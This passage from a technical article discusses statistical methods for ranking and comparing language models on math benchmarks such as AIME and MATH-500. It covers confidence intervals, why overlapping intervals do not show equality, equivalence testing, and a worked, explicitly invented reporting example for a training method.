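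This is good evidence for ranking by the average instead of pass@k when average accuracy is what matters, although the comparison favours the average because the reference ranking is itself an average. The Bayesian estimate and the plain average rank the models identically, so the comparison doesn't show that the Bayesian estimate ranks them better.

When the researchers used the intervals to give neighbouring models the same rank if they couldn't separate them, the 20 models had only 11 distinct ranks on AIME 2025, 13 on AIME 2024 and 14 on each of the other two tests. In a simulation with 30 questions, two models averaging 60.8% and 62.1% needed about 285 runs each before the gap typically reached 1.96 standard errors.

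### Why overlapping intervals don't make two models equal

The abstract of *Don't Pass@k* advises calling a difference meaningful only when the two models' intervals don't overlap. This rule is stricter than a test at the 5% level. If both scores have a standard error of s, their 95% intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.92s. But the standard error of the gap is √2 × s if the results are independent, so a gap of 2.77s is already significant.

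Suppose two models score 80% and 86% on MATH-500. Their intervals run from 76.5% to 83.5% and from 83.0% to 89.0%, so they overlap. Yet the gap is 2.5 standard errors even if the models' results are unrelated, and a paired comparison would usually make it clearer still. The body of the paper uses the better rule, which divides the gap by its own standard error. (It asks for 1.645 standard errors and calls this 95% confidence. That is the one-sided figure, and the usual two-sided test asks for 1.96.)

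A gap that isn't significant doesn't prove equality either. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 100% on AIME 2026, so they don't differ on any question, but the Bonett-Price interval for their difference is still ±8.7 points. *TCSAlgBench* reports that the same two configurations scored 83.6% and 70.0% on ArXivMath for June 2026.

To show that two models are practically equal, one has to choose in advance a gap that is too small to matter, say 3 points, and then find that the whole interval for the difference lies between −3 and +3 points. Thirty questions are too few to show this for a pool of similar problems.

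### Reporting one AIME result

Fang and colleagues give intervals for their scores only in an appendix. Their starting model scored 8.44% on AIME 2026, with 32 answers to each question. Resampling the questions gave a 95% interval of ±8.10 points. This is a good way to report a single score, but a symmetrical interval is doubtful so close to zero. Anglin's adjustment of the Wilson formula would give about 3% to 21% instead of 0.3% to 16.5%.

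A paper about a training method also needs to compare the trained model with the model before training. In this invented example, the trained model has the same solve rates as the earlier model that averages 76.7% (20 questions always solved, six half the time, four never). Before training, the model's solve rate was 50 percentage points lower on five questions and 50 points higher on one.

| What to report | Result |
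|---|---|
| Test | AIME 2026, both papers, 30 questions |
| Answers | 16 per question from each model, with the same settings |
| Average score | 76.7%, against 70.0% for the baseline |
| Main target | Average on similar questions |
| 95% interval for the score | 61% to 87% |
| Paired gain over the baseline | +6.7 points (−1.4 to +14.8) |
| Same gain on these 30 questions only | +6.7 points (+3.7 to +9.6) |

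The 30 question averages give the score a standard error of 6.7 points, which corresponds to an effective sample of 37 questions. The Wilson interval is then calculated with 37 as the number of questions. The usual formula would give an interval of 64% to 90%.

The gain on each question is the trained model's average score minus the baseline's, and the interval is the mean gain plus or minus 2.05 standard errors. In Arawjo's simulations of scores with partial credit, this kind of interval contained the true value 95% of the time with 30 questions. It is less accurate here because 24 of the 30 differences are zero. The last row includes only the run-to-run noise of the two models.

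These numbers are enough to claim that training raised the score on AIME 2026, but not yet that it made the model better at problems of that kind, because the whole gain comes from six questions. Publishing both models' results on every question would let other researchers combine them with results from the next contest.
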